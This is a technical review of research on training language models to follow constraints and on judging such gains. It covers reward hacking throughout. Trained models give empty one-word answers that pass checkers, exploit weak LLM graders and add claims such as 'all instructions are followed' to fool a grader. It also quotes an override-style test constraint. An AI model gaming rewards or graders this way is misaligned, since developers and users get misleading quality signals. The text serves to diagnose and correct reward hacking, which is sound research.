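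The published numbers for one model therefore support an IFBench gain of 15.7 to 19.1 points. Comparing with the finished Tülu 3 is a sensible way to test whether the new recipe beats the old one, but measuring what the training changed requires a comparison with the starting model.

### How far the gain carries

Pyatkin and colleagues included IFEval's 25 constraint types in their training, so some of the IFEval gain comes from practice on the test's own constraints. In separate runs, they combined their 29 new training types with 5 to 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many IFEval types were included.

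They also varied the numbers inside the constraints. In one run, they trained on sentence limits from 20 to 40 and tested on limits from 1 to 20. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values scored as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better. The model's skill therefore depends partly on the values it practised, and more varied training reduces that dependence.

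Another experiment left out one category of constraint from training at a time. Leaving out length or keywords hurt IFEval scores most, while leaving out letter case or format made little difference. The second result may not show transfer from other categories, because the starting model already scored 94.2% on format and had little left to learn there.

The IFBench gain is the best evidence of breadth, but some of IFBench's constraint types overlap with those used in training. Pyatkin and colleagues present their training and test lists as separate, yet both include, in almost the same words, a constraint to place a given keyword as the *m*-th word of the *n*-th sentence. Other types are similar. The training list has a constraint requiring one palindrome, and the test list has one requiring ten. Another training constraint requires one keyword once and a second keyword twice, and a test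 constraint extends this to four keywords. Most IFBench types have no obvious counterpart in training, and a 19-point gain is too large for a handful of types to explain. Still, anyone claiming generalisation should report the score without the overlapping types.

Part of a gain may also be unrelated to the constraint reward. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two models on mathematics alone, with a reward for correct final answers. The models' average IFEval pass rates rose by 6.5 and 7.9 points, and their IFBench pass rates by 3.2 and 1.6. Neither was a chat model, so they probably had more to gain from any training than Tülu 3 8B DPO did. A run with an unrelated reward would show how much of an IF-RLVR gain comes from reinforcement learning in general.

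The gain carries over at least partly to new types of constraint. None of these experiments rewords the test prompts, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold on cousin prompts.

### Full marks for very little

The fall on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3 suggests that the trained model gives worse answers even when the request has no added constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues also found lower quality on the constrained prompts. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) investigated this loss in detail in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

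They began with current frontier models and scored the same IFBench answers twice, once for adherence and once for quality. Adherence was prompt-level loose accuracy. Quality was the average 1-to-10 rating from three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models with higher adherence tended to have lower quality.

Weaker writing ability could have explained this, so Yoon and colleagues also gave the models the requests without the constraints. All the models they compared this way scored highly. Adding the constraints lowered quality for all of them, and lowered it most for the models with the highest adherence. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request without constraints with a full explanation, which the judges scored 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the checker but scored 2.00 with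 the judges.

This comparison can't show that training caused the problem, because the models differ in many other ways. The scoring would also produce some negative relationship between adherence and quality even if every model wrote the best possible answer under the constraints it followed. A model that ignores an awkward constraint loses adherence but keeps its quality score, because quality is rated only against the request.

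Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. Ai2's OLMo 3 family includes three pairs of public models, each with a version from after DPO but before reinforcement learning and a version from after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version had higher adherence and lower quality. But the reinforcement learning covered other tasks as well as constraints, so these pairs don't isolate the effect of the constraint reward.

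### Five matched runs

To isolate it, Yoon and colleagues ran IF-RLVR themselves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B DPO. They used Pyatkin and colleagues' 95,373 training prompts, which have one to five constraints each. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality in these experiments. The table also includes results for CALIF, the correction that Yoon and colleagues propose.

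| | Starting models | After IF-RLVR | After CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench adherence (%) | 26.98 | 44.93 | 34.64 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality, constraints failed before and passed after | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |
| Change in quality, constraints passed before and after | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Rubric scores above the starting model's | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |

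IF-RLVR raised adherence by 18 points but lowered quality by 1.55, with quality falling in all five runs. Quality fell most on IFBench's word-level constraints, such as a limit on repeating words. Adherence also rose most on these constraints, and the answers became much shorter. Pyatkin and colleagues found their largest gain in the same category, where Tülu 3 8B DPO's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

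In one example, the model was asked what a piece of Python code does, with the constraint that no word may appear more than five times. The starting model explained the code in three sentences, met the constraint and got 7 out of 10 for quality. After IF-RLVR, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint but got 1 out of 10 for quality.

The rubric scores come from three benchmarks, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which give nine measures for each of the five models, or 45 comparisons in all. The measures cover the content of an answer as well as its form. Fourteen scores improved after IF-RLVR, and four of those were ComplexBench's format score, which is closest to what the checkers reward. ComplexBench's utility score, which covers usefulness and factual accuracy, fell in every run, by between 0.7 and 10.2 points. Because several measures come from the same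 answers, the 45 comparisons amount to far fewer than 45 independent tests.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in *LIFT*. Training on the 29 constraint types from Pyatkin and colleagues barely improved scores on the paper's own document-writing benchmark, often led to reward hacking, and lowered scores on AdvancedIF.

The habit of skipping to a short answer may carry over to other tasks. When Wei and colleagues trained their two models with IF-RLVR, the models increasingly opened their answers to mathematics problems with a result instead of a derivation. They also solved fewer competition problems, whether they had four or 32 attempts to get each one right. Experiments that controlled how answers opened showed that the opening affected success. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

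### Is the loss a fair price for obedience?

A user who asks for something difficult may have to accept a plainer answer. If that explained the drop in quality, the drop wouldn't count against the training.

Obeying the constraint clearly lowers answer quality on some prompts. Three of IFBench's 58 constraint types only ask the model to copy text, and one of them reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests". A model that obeys will score very badly on the original request. But if these types make up about 5% of prompts, as they do of constraint types, they can't explain much of the measured 1.55-point fall in average quality. Even if obeying them took quality on those prompts from the starting average of 4.51 to the minimum of 1, the overall average would fall by less than 0.2 points.

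Many other constraints, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, make a good answer harder to write but not impossible. Obeying them could lower quality considerably, and they belong to the word-level group, where quality fell most. Some of the 2.05-point drop on newly met constraints is therefore probably a reasonable consequence of obeying them.

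The 1.26-point drop on constraints that the model already met is harder to justify, because the starting model could meet the constraint and give a better answer, as it did with the Python code. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 is also hard to justify, since its requests don't include IFBench's constraints.

The quality ratings also have problems. Yoon and colleagues took their judge prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues. It is meant to rate how well an answer serves the request without the added constraints, but it tells the judge to "determine if it meets the specified constraints". A judge given only the request can't check the added constraints, and may treat something the user asked for, such as list items that begin with "!?!?", as a fault. This would lower the scores of answers that follow the constraints, and would lower the average score more after training, when more answers follow them.

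The judge might also prefer long answers, and IF-RLVR cut the average answer on Qwen3-1.7B from 485 tokens (pieces of text) to 152. But length alone doesn't earn a high rating. Another version of the reward, described below, produced answers of 1,677 tokens, and the same judge gave those an even lower average of 1.91.

These faults make the exact size of the loss uncertain, and human ratings of a sample of answers would help measure it. The faults are unlikely to have created the loss, because utility also fell in all five runs on the rubric benchmarks. Those benchmarks grade answers on what the user asked for, including the constraints, so answers aren't penalized for following them.

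It is less clear whether larger models lose as much, since the trained models had between 1.7 and eight billion parameters. Stronger models may suffer less. Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the best starting model on most of the rubric measures, improved on six of its nine rubric scores after IF-RLVR, and its utility score fell by only 0.7 points. The smallest model, without reasoning, scored lower on all nine. The frontier results show that very large models can also give thin answers, but not that a constraint reward caused this.

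The training data may contribute too. Two of the 29 new training types tell the model to repeat the request and "do not answer the actual request!", and a third tells it to copy an instruction without following it. The checker rightly rewards obeying these prompts, but they may also teach the model that the request matters less than the constraint. Repeating the training without these types would show whether they contribute.

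### A reward that takes account of the request

CALIF stands for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It starts from a standard result in probability, Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer, given both the request and the constraints, depends on two things:

*log p(answer | request, constraints) = log p(constraints | answer, request) + log p(answer | request) + a term that is the same for every answer*

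The first term on the right favours answers that meet the constraints, and the checkers stand in for it. The second term, which IF-RLVR leaves out, concerns how natural the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. The word "config" does very badly on this second term, even though it does well on the first.

Yoon and colleagues estimate the second term with a frozen copy of the starting model. They give it the request without the constraints and measure the average log-probability it assigns to each token of the answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, this average was −1.50 for the starting model's own IFBench answers, a typical probability of about 22% per token. For the trained model's answers after IF-RLVR, it was −5.91, or about 0.3%, so the starting model would hardly ever have given those answers to the request alone.

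Rewarding high likelihood directly doesn't work, because the most predictable text is repetitive. When Yoon and colleagues tried it, the average rose to −0.68, answers more than tripled in length to 1,677 tokens, and the quality score fell to 1.91. CALIF therefore aims for a normal range of likelihood.

Before training, the starting model answers each training prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The frozen copy then scores how likely each answer is given the request alone. The constrained answer's score is the floor, since it shows how well the model served the request before training. The unconstrained answer's score is the ceiling, because meeting a constraint shouldn't make an answer more natural than one written freely. During training, each new answer is scored the same way, and its reward depends on where its score falls relative to the floor and ceiling.

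| Likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the floor | Share of constraints met |
| Between floor and ceiling | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if at least one is met |
| Above the ceiling | 0 |

If the floor is higher than the ceiling, there is no bonus, and only answers above the ceiling lose their reward. CALIF doesn't need a judge, and it needs at most one extra pass of the frozen model over each answer.

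GRPO measures each reward against the rest of its group, so even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect. If all eight answers to a prompt meet the constraints and four of them earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.1 and 1. Their standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Once a model reliably meets a constraint, the bonus alone determines which answers become more likely. This may be why every bonus that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1, improved adherence and preserved quality.

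They tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Adherence (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
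| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

Without the floor, the model behaves as it does after IF-RLVR. Without the ceiling, its answers grow longer and somewhat worse. Estimating the two limits from eight answers instead of one makes little difference.

GRPO's ordinary penalty for drifting from the starting model did not work as a substitute. Yoon and colleagues had to make the penalty 50 times stronger to restore quality to 3.98, and at that strength adherence rose by less than one point, to 23.00%.

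Across the five runs, CALIF raised adherence by 7.7 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 18-point gain. Quality stayed level, and 40 of the 45 rubric scores rose. Three of the five that fell were utility scores, and utility changed by less than a point in every run. CALIF seems to preserve the usefulness of answers without improving it. GPT-5.6 Sol compared 1,500 pairs of answers in both orders and preferred CALIF's answer in 1,065 pairs and IF-RLVR's in 222.

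The other ten points of IF-RLVR's gain were not necessarily worthless, because CALIF may make hard constraints less attractive. If the starting model ignores a difficult constraint when it writes its reference answer, that answer is natural and sets a high floor. An answer that meets the constraint may be less natural for good reasons, and it then gets no bonus. The constraints newly met under CALIF may therefore be the easier ones, which could partly explain their small loss of quality (0.28 points).

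### Asking whether the answer serves the intent

Another remedy is to add a second grader that takes the request into account, and Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference model for this. An answer that met at least one constraint earned an extra point if the preference model rated it favorably and lost half a point if not. The resulting model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It avoided most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but kept less than half of the IFEval gain and about a quarter of the IFBench gain. The runs differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the actual trade-off may be less steep.

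Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, rewarded an answer only if it passed all the constraint checks and a second grader, IntentCheck. IntentCheck is a judge that identifies what the user wants and decides whether the answer delivers it. Some of the constraint checks also use a judge. The team chose prompts that the model generating the data passed in one to four of eight attempts, so that most groups of answers would contain both successes and failures.

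Separate trip-wire prompts measure reward hacking. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like "<<title>>". A program then checks the answer for known shortcuts, in this case copying the placeholder instead of writing a title. These prompts are never used in training, so the model can't learn to avoid detection.

IntentCheck cut the share of trip-wire prompts answered with a shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. That share peaked at 65.7% in a run that used only code checks as the reward. A version trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best model trained with it scored 87.4%, so the more trustworthy training produced the lower score. A small penalty for drift didn't prevent the shortcuts, which fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that only a strong penalty restores quality.

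| Model | IFEval, before and after (%) | FollowBench, before and after (%) | Average of 12 general tests, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 → 83.7 | 52.0 → 56.1 | 67.0 → 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.5 → 87.4 | 62.6 → 66.8 | 75.3 → 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.9 → 80.2 | 53.5 → 56.5 | 56.4 → 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 → 85.4 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 83.4 → 83.3 |

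IFEval's constraint types were in the training data, so FollowBench is the better test of whether the gains extend to other constraints. The gains on FollowBench are smaller but consistent, although GPT-4o graded its open-ended questions. The trip wires cover only four known patterns, such as copied placeholders and empty lists. A one-word answer like "config" might match none of them, so a low trip-wire rate doesn't show that the answers are substantial.

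Goldstein and colleagues train on prompts that ask for a document and specify what each section must cover. These content requirements account for most of the reward, so an empty but well-formatted document earns almost nothing. Training on these prompts didn't lower AdvancedIF scores. However, a model has to judge whether the content requirements are met, and theirs reached an F1 score of only 0.73 against human verdicts. With any of these remedies, the reward depends on a model's judgement as well as on code.

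### Which reading fits each result

The thin answers are not measurement artefacts. "Config" repeats no word more than five times, and a human checker would pass it too. Other artefacts may still be present. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for instance, uses the same verifier for the training reward and for the IFEval and IFBench scores, so any answer the verifier wrongly passes in training can wrongly pass again in the test. Yoon and colleagues' use of loose accuracy removes some formatting effects, but the published scores don't show how much of any gain here depends on the code checker's quirks.

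Pyatkin and colleagues' IFEval gain is best read as narrow, because it comes from constraint types the model was trained on and shrinks when the constraints use numbers outside the trained range. Their IFBench gain is broader, since most of its constraint types were new to the model. But the model's answers got worse, so this still isn't a broad improvement in the full sense. Adherence also rose while quality fell in Yoon and colleagues' five IF-RLVR runs, where Qwen3-4B with reasoning came closest to being an exception. The OLMo 3 pairs show the same pattern, but the cause is less certain.

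Of these results, CALIF's smaller gain comes closest to a broad improvement, because quality stayed stable and scores rose on most rubric measures. IFDecorator's gain may also come close. Its FollowBench and general scores are encouraging, but quality ratings of the answers that passed the checkers would strengthen the case.

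## Judging a gain trained against a language-model grader

Developers often use a judge to supply the reward for constraints that code can't check. Training then makes the answers that the judge credits more likely, including those it credits wrongly. The judge's false credit rate can therefore be higher on the trained model's answers than on the starting model's. If the same judge also scores the trained model, the result is partly circular, because the judge repeats its mistakes and counts the wrongly credited answers as adherence.

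The score still carries some information, because real improvements also raise it. Using a different judge removes the errors that the two judges don't share, but a close relative of the training grader may share many of them, and may also score its own family's outputs too high. Scoring with code avoids the problem when the requirements can be checked that way. For example, when Peng and colleagues used only QwQ-32B as the reward, the IFEval score, which is computed without a judge, rose by 13 points.

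### Two training graders and a panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a judge-trained gain holds up under other graders. They used questions from medicine and science, each with its own rubric. A typical criterion requires the answer to list at least three symptoms of a disease. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share that the training grader marks as met:

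*reward = weight of the criteria marked as met / weight of all criteria*

For each of two subjects, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO once against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, gpt-oss-120B. The four runs otherwise had the same settings. Three reference graders from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but their grades were never used as rewards. All the graders used the same rubrics and grading prompt, so any disagreement comes from the graders themselves.

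| Training grader and subject | Agreement with panel (%) | Wrongly credited, share of all criteria (%) | Agreement with human experts (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 0.745 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 0.802 |
| gpt-oss-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 0.801 |

The panel's members scored between 0.794 and 0.813 against the human experts, about the same as gpt-oss-120B, so when the panel disagrees with the strong grader, either could be right. The answers the experts labelled came from older GPT-4 models, so their labels don't show how well the panel grades answers that training has shaped.

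### The exploitation rate

Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

*exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference graders reject / weight of all newly credited criteria*

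Suppose the training grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. The three reference graders all accept five of them, split on two, and all reject three. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. This measure is conservative because it counts the two split cases as legitimate. If two of the three graders had rejected each of those cases, a majority rule would have given 50%. The rate also depends on the criteria's weights. If the three rejected criteria had a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the rate would be 6/13, or 46%.

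With the weak grader, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, trained on medicine with the weak grader, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Some of this would have appeared even if the model had learned no exploitation, because an imperfect grader newly credits some unmet criteria whenever a model writes a fresh answer. The panel's scores suggest that the starting model met 25% to 30% of the medical criteria. If so, the graders' error rates imply that about a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits and about a sixth of gpt-oss-120B's were wrong before training. The strong grader's exploitation rate of 15% to 21% is roughly what its ordinary errors would produce. The rise in the rate under the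 weak grader is much better evidence of exploitation than the level of either grader's rate. An evaluator can measure the rate to expect without training by sampling the starting model twice and calculating the exploitation rate between the two samples.

Part of a gain can still be real when the rate is high. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The model had improved by the rubric's standards, but much less than its training reward suggested.

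HealthBench, which was not used in training, gave similar results. GPT-4.1 graded 1,000 of its conversations at intervals during the medical runs. The starting model scored 21.4%. The run with the weak grader peaked at 29.3% after 200 updates and then fell to 27.7%, still six points above the starting score. The run with the strong grader peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The paper reports that the weak-grader run lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the scores it lists give 19%.

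OpenAI made both training graders as well as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so neither check is fully independent. The panel therefore probably underestimates the exploitation rate, because one lenient OpenAI model is enough to prevent a unanimous rejection. The shared developer could also inflate the gains on HealthBench. Each setting had only one training run.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types. The examples in this table are invented, based on a hypothetical rubric for the blog post on sleep.

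| Type of error | Share of cases (%) | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | Gives three tips and a reason for each | Three tips, with reasons for two |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6 | Tells readers to see a doctor if the problem lasts a month | Says that long-term sleeplessness "shouldn't be ignored" |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact requirement | 29.4 | Explains how to get back to sleep after waking at night | Explains how to fall asleep at bedtime |

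The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Language models described and classified the cases, so the boundaries between types are approximate.

The graders' most common error was to accept an answer that met only one of two required conditions, even though the prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing. Splitting compound criteria is therefore probably a better fix than a stricter prompt. Asking the grader to quote the passage that meets a criterion might keep it from accepting content that is only implied, since it would have nothing exact to quote.

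### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-judge panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with the starting model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Starting model | Trained model |
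|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a plausible explanation for the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria against errors and unwanted content had only 8.6%. Adding material could therefore raise a score much more than it could lower it, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a rebalanced rubric, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

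The judges' prompt in this comparison favoured shorter answers. It asked for a conciseness rating and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the starting model. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only about a quarter of a point. The direction of the result is more certain than its size.

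IF-RLVR had the opposite effect on length, and some answers shrank to a single word. In both cases the reward covers a list of requirements and omits other things that make an answer good. CALIF addresses this for code-checked constraints, but a longer list of criteria can't include every way an answer might be bad.

### A warning that needs no panel

It is expensive to run three frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the probabilities of the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's system message and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then measure how likely the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

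*gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric*

The gap is normally negative because these answers are more natural when the model can see the rubric. For example, averages of −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it give a gap of −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. If the reward keeps rising after the gap stops closing, the model may be learning to satisfy the grader instead of the rubric.

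The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stalled or reversed midway through training while the training reward kept rising. The practical benefit was modest, though, because in the three medical runs with models of different sizes, stopping where the training reward was highest lost no more than about two points on the panel's score.

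Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no such signal can be guaranteed to catch false credit when a model is trained with a fixed, imperfect grader. The grader could return the same verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted answer is correct and another where some are wrong. The prompts, answers, rewards and model probabilities would be the same in both, so no signal calculated from them could distinguish the two cases.

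The self-internalization gap requires the extra assumption that the model writes good answers when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel, which scored such answers between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine. Moya and colleagues show that this kind of outside evidence is necessary. Anyone relying on the gap in a new subject would first have to repeat the check.

Moya and colleagues also show how reward can rise while performance falls. Let *p* be the share of answers the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct answer, then:

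*share of correct answers = p × (1 − q)*

If the grader's acceptance rate, *p*, rises from 60% to 90% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 50%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 48% to 45%. The reward depends only on *p*, so it rises by 30 points.

In one extreme demonstration, a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a correct ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of its answers were correct. Labels on a fraction of accepted answers can therefore be enough to correct a bad reward, at least when the labels are accurate. The experiment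 made cheating unusually easy, and the model had practised it beforehand, so these figures don't predict what happens in ordinary training.

### Rubrics for explicit instructions

During training, the model sees explicit instructions, such as a request for at least 400 words, but not the criteria in medical and scientific rubrics. For those rubrics, it has to learn what a good answer would contain. The panel scored the starting model at 0.75 when its prompt included the medical rubric, about twice the best score from training with the weak grader and no rubric in the prompt.

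The exploitation rates therefore probably don't transfer to explicit instructions. The self-internalization gap may not be useful there either, since a rubric that only restates the prompt gives the model no new information. The three kinds of grading error should transfer, because they arise when a grader compares an answer with a criterion, wherever the criterion came from. A rubric built from the user's constraints can still leave out response quality.

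In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on explicit instructions with a rubric reward. Their benchmark has 1,645 prompts covering complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and system messages. Human experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics, which have up to 20 criteria, and an answer succeeds only if it meets every criterion. For training, a fine-tuned model wrote the rubrics, and a fine-tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick graded the answers.

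| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Evaluation grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 | o3-mini |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 | o3-mini |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 | Code |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which graded the main gain, is unrelated to the training grader, so the result is less circular than a self-graded one. But the two graders used the same grading prompt, and both were far from perfect, with F1 scores of 0.723 for o3-mini and 0.728 for the training grader against human labels. He and colleagues don't report how often the two make the same mistakes. The score on IFEval, the only one that didn't depend on a judge, hardly moved. This doesn't refute the gain, because IFEval may have had too little room left for improvement or its constraints may be too different from the training prompts, but it means the evidence for the gain comes from o3-mini's grades.

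The reward also resembled the benchmark's scoring rule, giving an answer 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the share of criteria met instead gave 53.6% on AdvancedIF. He et al. suggest that the strict reward did better partly because it matches how such benchmarks count success. A score based on individual criteria might therefore have favoured the share-based reward. They report 55.7% for a mixture of the two, but its three category scores average 52.8%, so the mixture may have scored lowest of the three rewards.

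In He and colleagues' early experiments, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader. They fine-tuned the grader to agree better with people and added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be free of artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete and not cut off. They say this fully solved the problem in their experiments, but the published evidence is one pair of example answers for each measure.

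One of the examples is also less reassuring than it looks, because the better answer still breaks two of the prompt's constraints. The prompt asks for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks and a first paragraph of around 50 words. The model trained with the original grader repeated the invitation over and over, with comments on its own punctuation. The model trained with the fine-tuned grader wrote an invitation without this visible cheating, but with ten exclamation marks and a first paragraph of 34 words. A short program could have checked both constraints.

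### Accurate graders that fail in training

A grader can do well on a fixed test and still provide a poor reward for training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in mathematics, where a grader compares an answer with a known solution. When rule-based programs accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they missed about 14% of correct answers, usually because the form was unexpected. They missed more when the answers came from stronger models. Such errors can hide part of a real gain, while exploiting a judge's flaws can raise scores without any real gain.

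Huang and colleagues then added a small judge to review only the answers that the program had rejected. Without further tuning, the judge raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the judge for grading improved its accuracy on fixed test answers but made it a worse source of reward. After about 450 updates, the model began to earn high rewards with answers that had no mathematical content. The training reward jumped while the score from GPT-4o, their reference grader, fell steeply. The best checkpoint of that run reached only 55.6%.

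The fixed test missed the weakness because it contained ordinary answers, while training led the model to produce unusual ones. When Huang and colleagues tested the judges on deliberately misleading answers, one kind fooled the fine-tuned judge 35% of the time, up from about 22% before tuning. But the untuned judge also had high failure rates on this test and caused no visible problems in training. Such a test can therefore reveal a weakness without showing whether a particular model will learn to exploit it.

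A judge trained to give its verdict without writing out its reasoning was much harder to exploit. When it supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate in an evaluation, but it may also give a model in training more to exploit. This result comes from one training run, and the judge also differed in size and training data, so it only justifies testing both kinds of judge.

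*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task with an exact answer, so it didn't need a reference grader. A four-billion-parameter model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and a program calculated which features of the request had decided the outcome. The starting model's explanations had a true score of 0.731. Training with the true score as the reward raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

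They also trained with graders that were wrong in known ways. One checked whether the features in the explanation were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to list about eight features when three were enough. By the end of training, this grader's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. Another grader used a policy with one rule missing. Its score was only about 0.62 in training, yet the true score rose to 0.875. A training reward can therefore overstate or understate the true score.

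GRPO explains much of this, since it compares answers to the same prompt and ignores how high they score overall. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each grader's selection error before training, meaning the chance that it prefers the worse of two answers. Unlike Huang and colleagues' fixed test, their answer pairs included padded and irrelevant explanations of the sort that training might encourage. The grader that ignored irrelevant features had a selection error of 21%, and the one with the missing rule had 4%. At the same ranking error, over-generous graders did more damage than over-strict ones.

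In a second implementation, the over-generous grader again did worse than the exact reward in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the first implementation. The team couldn't explain the difference. A language-model judge that did well on the selection test caused no measurable harm, with a final true score of 0.865. However, this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, while exact code did the rest. The result is weak evidence about how well a judge would do if it had to decide by itself whether an answer meets a constraint.

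### Checks to ask for

A claim that judge-based training improved instruction following should come with scores from a held-out grader for both the starting model and the trained model. The held-out grader should be from a different model family than the training grader and preferably use a different grading prompt. If the gain is 12 points under the training grader and 7 under the held-out one, up to 5 points may come from the model learning the training grader's preferences. The gap could also arise because the held-out grader makes more random errors, which would shrink a real gain.

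Human labels can show whether the gain is real, and they are most useful where the training grader's verdict changed. Suppose there are 1,000 criteria, and after training the grader newly credits 150 and withdraws credit from 50, for a gain of ten points. People then label both models' answers on these 200 criteria without knowing which model wrote which. They find that 80 of the 150 new credits are real improvements, 30 of the 50 withdrawals are real losses, and the rest reflect no real change. The real gain from these 200 criteria is therefore 50 out of 1,000, or five points. People also need to label a smaller sample of the criteria where the verdict didn't change, because the grader may have credited both answers when only one met the criterion.

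The third check is an evaluation without the rubric. People, or judges unrelated to the training grader, read the full prompt and the answers from the starting and trained models, in both orders, and choose the better answer. The prompt has to include the user's constraints, or the raters may mistake obedience for a fault. The rating instructions shouldn't favour long or short answers unless the user asked for one. If raters prefer the starting model, the gain in adherence may still be real, but response quality fell.

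## Re-scoring stored outputs to separate format from behaviour

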